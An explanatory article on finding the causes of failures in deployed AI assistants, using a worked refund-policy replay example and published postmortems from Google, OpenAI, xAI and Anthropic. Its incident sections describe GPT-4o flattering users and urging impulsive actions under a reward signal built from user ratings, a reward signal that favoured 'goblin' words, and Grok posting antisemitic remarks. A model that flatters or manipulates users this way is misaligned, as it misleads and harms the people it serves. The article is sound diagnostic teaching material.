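If a web archive shows that the page stating the 60-day policy was public before the model's training ended, the model could have learned the figure from that page. Only the provider can check whether the page was in the training data.

Pang and colleagues distinguish methods that analyze an output afterwards from those that put a marker into the data beforehand. To use a marker in future cases, the shop could add a unique reference code to each version of its refund policy. If a closed model later outputs the old version's code without having received the page, that page or a copy of it was almost certainly in its training data. If the model doesn't output the code, the shop learns little, because a model can reproduce a return limit without reproducing the code printed beside it.

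## Causes that act together and what published investigations established

Comparing versions is simplest when only one thing has changed. Suppose the shop rebuilds its search index and switches to a new model in the same week, and complaints about the 60-day answer rise sharply. An engineer who restores the old model and sees the complaints stop will probably blame the new model, even though restoring the old index might also have stopped them.

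### Replaying all four combinations

To find out, the investigator tests each index with each model. The index determines which passages go into the prompt, so the investigator runs the customer's question through both indexes, stores the two prompts and sends each one to both models many times. The instructions, the documents and the sampling settings stay the same throughout. In this invented example, the assistant answers "60 days" at the following rates:

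| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old index | 2% | 5% |
| New index | 4% | 40% |

The new index alone adds 2 percentage points to the failure rate, and the new model alone adds 3. If the two effects simply added up, the failure rate with both changes would be 7%. If they multiplied, it would be 10%. The actual rate is 40%, so most of the increase occurs only when both changes are present. The interaction, which is the part that neither change produces alone, is

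$$40-4-5+2=33\text{ points}.$$

With 100 replays of each combination, this figure has a margin of error of about 12 points, so 400 replays are enough to detect the interaction.

Perhaps the new index ranks the old refund page above the current one, and the new model tends to answer from whichever page comes first. The old model usually answered from the page with the later date, so the order made little difference. Each team could have tested its change with the old version of the other component and found almost nothing wrong.

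With both changes in place, the failure rate is 40%. Restoring only the old index lowers it to 5%, and restoring only the old model lowers it to 4%. Each change therefore passes the but-for test. The shop can make the repair by reversing whichever change it needs less.

### Dividing the blame

A manager may still want to know how much of the failure each change caused. The Shapley value, which averages a factor's effect over every order of adding the factors, gives an answer. The index adds 2 points if it changes first and 35 if it changes second, and the model adds 3 or 36:

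$$\phi_{\text{index}}=\frac{2+35}{2}=18.5,\qquad \phi_{\text{model}}=\frac{3+36}{2}=19.5.$$

The two shares add up to the full increase of 38 points. They are nearly equal because the formula gives each change half of the 33-point interaction. This equal split is a convention, and the replays don't support it over any other. Another option is to assign the whole interaction to the change that came second. The model would then get 36 points and the index 2 if the index changed first, or the model 3 and the index 35 if the model changed first.

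The shares also depend on which suspected causes the investigator includes. The old refund page was in the database during all four tests, so it gets no share. If deleting it lowered the failure rate to 1% in every combination, including the page as a third suspected cause would give Shapley values of 14.5 points for the page, 12.5 for the model and 12 for the index. The page would then have the largest share, although the index and the model work as before.

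So the split can't identify the root cause, which usually means the fault to correct so that the failure doesn't return. Which fault that is depends partly on what each component was supposed to do. If the shop's rules require the ingestion job to remove withdrawn policies, the job is at fault whatever share the page gets.

Testing every combination of suspected changes soon requires many replays. Three changes have eight combinations, five have 32 and ten have 1,024, which would take 102,400 replays at 100 per combination. A smaller plan tests no changes, all changes, each change alone, and all changes but one, leaving out each in turn. For ten changes, that is 22 combinations. This plan would find the pair in the refund example, but it could miss the causes when either of two separate pairs can produce the failure, because no single change would start the failure and undoing any single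 change would not stop it.

Companies have run into similar problems in products with millions of users, and some have published what they found. Their accounts are selective and may leave out tests that a company ran.

### Retrieved content

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews feature, which puts generated answers in search results, recommended using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google's post about this and similar errors, *AI Overviews* (2024), attributes the advice to sarcastic or trolling content from discussion forums. Wang and colleagues attribute it more specifically to a joke Reddit comment in the model's context.

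As evidence, Google describes a review of the faulty answers for common patterns. It gives more detail about the answer to another question, how many rocks a person should eat. Almost nobody had asked that before, and few serious web pages covered it. One of the only pages to address it at all was a satirical article republished on a geological software company's website. Google also says that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, so an investigator should first confirm that the application gave the reported answer.

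Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and on advice from user-generated content. It doesn't report how often the glue answer appeared before or after them, or what happened when the joke was removed from the context. It gives only one rate, fewer than one in 7 million queries, for answers that broke its content policies, and advice can be false without breaking them.

The advice later came back, according to 9to5Google, when a search for how much glue to add to pizza produced an answer based on news articles about the original mistake. The changes had evidently not stopped the system from treating a page that mentioned glue as a source of advice. Google's explanation also leaves open how much the model contributed, since a better model might have recognized the joke.

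### Training

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

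A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described a joint cause. The update combined several changes, including ones for user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that training uses to make some answers more likely. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

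OpenAI restored the previous version, which supports the claim that the update caused the problem. But a rollback reverses every part of an update at once, so it can't show which parts were responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and gives no measurements of the changes' effects, separately or together. Testing all combinations of just the three named changes would require eight trained models.

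Testing changes together helps only if the tests measure the failure in question. The company evaluated the combined model before release and the results looked good, but none of the evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers did feel that the model's behavior was slightly off.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) provides stronger evidence about a less harmful problem. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. In traffic from a later version, the company found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic.

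The investigators then found that the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them, in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. They also found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, and that the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with these words. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy training and that later training on the models' own outputs probably contributed.

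Mentions fell in one version of GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. They rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality. The rise is consistent with the diagnosis, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Training the same model with and without the suspect reward would test the diagnosis more directly, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this. The relative effects of the reward and the recycled outputs are also unknown.

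### Instructions

On 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had restored outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours.

xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" on the instructions to find the harmful wording, and blamed three lines. They instructed Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to *groks instructies*, a repost of the company's thread, xAI deleted the whole set and then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies.

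That is good evidence that the instructions contributed. But the quoted statement gives no failure rates, so readers can't tell whether one line was enough or all three were needed.

Another possible cause was an earlier change to Grok's public instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Experts she interviewed also pointed to Grok's training and the material it draws on. The timing suggests the later update was the cause, but the earlier change may have been necessary too. xAI could test this by replaying the same posts with both sets of instructions, with each set alone and with neither.

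As with the second glue answer, publicity about the incident contributed to another failure. The newer Grok 4 gave bad answers when users asked for its surname. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), the model had no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI responded by changing the prompt, although the bad text came from web pages.

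### Several faults at once

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping faults in its serving systems:

- A routing error sent some short requests to servers configured for very long contexts.
- A misconfiguration sometimes gave high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
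- A change to the code that picks the next token exposed a bug in the compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chips.

The routing error began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. It became much worse after 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. An investigator who looked only for changes just before complaints surged on 29 August would have found the traffic change and could have missed the older error.

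Engineers first saw signs of the compiler bug in December 2024, when they noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. The following August, they traced the problem to calculations at two levels of numerical precision and wrote a small program that reproduced the mismatch. They corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes return completely wrong results.

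Engineers had difficulty reproducing the failures because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Even switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the failed conversations. They eventually reproduced the shortcut bug in a small test program, though the program gave correct results on ordinary processors. The company confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5. It couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, so it remains uncertain whether that model was affected, but the company reversed the change there as a precaution.

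A second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, concerns the company's coding assistant, which users had complained seemed forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic again found three causes, this time in the product around the model. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning and added an instruction limiting the length of responses. A bug also discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce at first, and the company took more than a week to confirm it.

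Engineers removed lines from the instructions and measured the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two versions of the model, and Anthropic removed the line that limited length. The company says the line did harm in combination with other prompt changes. Removing the line from the full prompt can show that it contributed to the drop, but measuring how it interacted with the other changes would also require testing it without them. Anthropic doesn't report that test, or how many of the complaints each of the three causes produced.

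### The evidence behind these findings

| Incident | Comparison of versions or dates | Replay or ablation | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glue on pizza | Not described | Not described | Web content behind the answers |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Previous version restored | Not described | User feedback, review of the training changes |
| Goblins | Several releases and stages of training | Training samples with and without the Nerdy prompt | Traffic by personality, reward scores, training data |
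| Grok's posts | Start time of the update | Instructions removed, triggering posts simulated | Not described |
| Claude serving faults | Deployment dates and rollbacks | Small program that reproduced one bug | User reports, shares of traffic affected |
| Claude Code | Dates of three product changes | Lines of the prompt removed | Code review |

*Evidence described in the companies' public accounts.*

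Comparing versions or dates usually narrowed the search to an update. Replay and ablation then helped most when engineers could remove the suspected cause in minutes, as they could with a line of instructions. Testing a training change the same way requires another training run, which may be why OpenAI explained its sycophantic update more tentatively than xAI explained Grok's posts.

Google and xAI traced some answers to web pages. Retrieval logs could have helped, but neither company mentions using them. None of the accounts describes activation patching, attribution graphs or any other study of activations. The closest is Anthropic's work on the token-picking code, which processes the model's scores after the last layer. The companies had the weights and may have tried more than they published, so these omissions aren't evidence that the methods were unused or unhelpful.

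### Why a successful fix doesn't prove the diagnosis

A fix can work without removing the cause. If the shop adds "the refund limit is 30 days" to the assistant's instructions, the answer will probably be right whether the fault lay in the index, the model or the old page. In April 2025, OpenAI likewise reduced much of GPT-4o's sycophancy by editing its instructions before the rollback, although it attributed the problem to training.

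A fix may also change more than its author intended. Restoring an old version of an application can restart servers, clear caches and reverse several updates at once. Some failures would have become rarer even without the fix, for instance because fewer customers ask about coats after winter.

A better test is to put the suspected cause back in a copy of the system and see whether the failure returns. Even then, the result shows only that the cause matters under the conditions tested. In the refund example, putting the new model back raises the failure rate from 4% to 40% with the new index, but only from 2% to 5% with the old index.

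The investigator should also swap the two refund pages in the old index's prompt, which tests a prediction specific to this diagnosis. If the new model follows whichever page comes first, the swap should raise its failure rate from 5% to near 40%. If the rate stays at 5%, the explanation about page order would be wrong, though restoring the old index would still be a good repair.

### What a sound finding should state

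A finding should give readers enough detail to judge the claim and repeat the test. For the refund example, it could contain the following:

- **The failure.** The assistant gives 60 days as the refund limit when the stored coat question is replayed.
- **The alternative tested.** The investigator replayed the question with the old and new versions of the index and the model, in all four combinations, and kept the instructions, documents and settings fixed.
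- **The failure rate before and after.** With both changes, 40 of 100 replays failed. Restoring the old index reduced this to 5 of 100, and restoring the old model reduced it to 4 of 100.
- **The causes not excluded.** The old refund page was present in every test, so it may also have been necessary. The replays used one customer's question and the current serving software, so they don't rule out other wordings or a serving fault on the original day.

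The rate must count wrong answers, because the share of requests affected by a fault can be very different from the share answered wrongly. Anthropic's 0.8% and 16% are shares of requests sent to the wrong servers. Some of those requests may still have received good answers, and some correctly routed requests may have received bad answers because of the other two faults.
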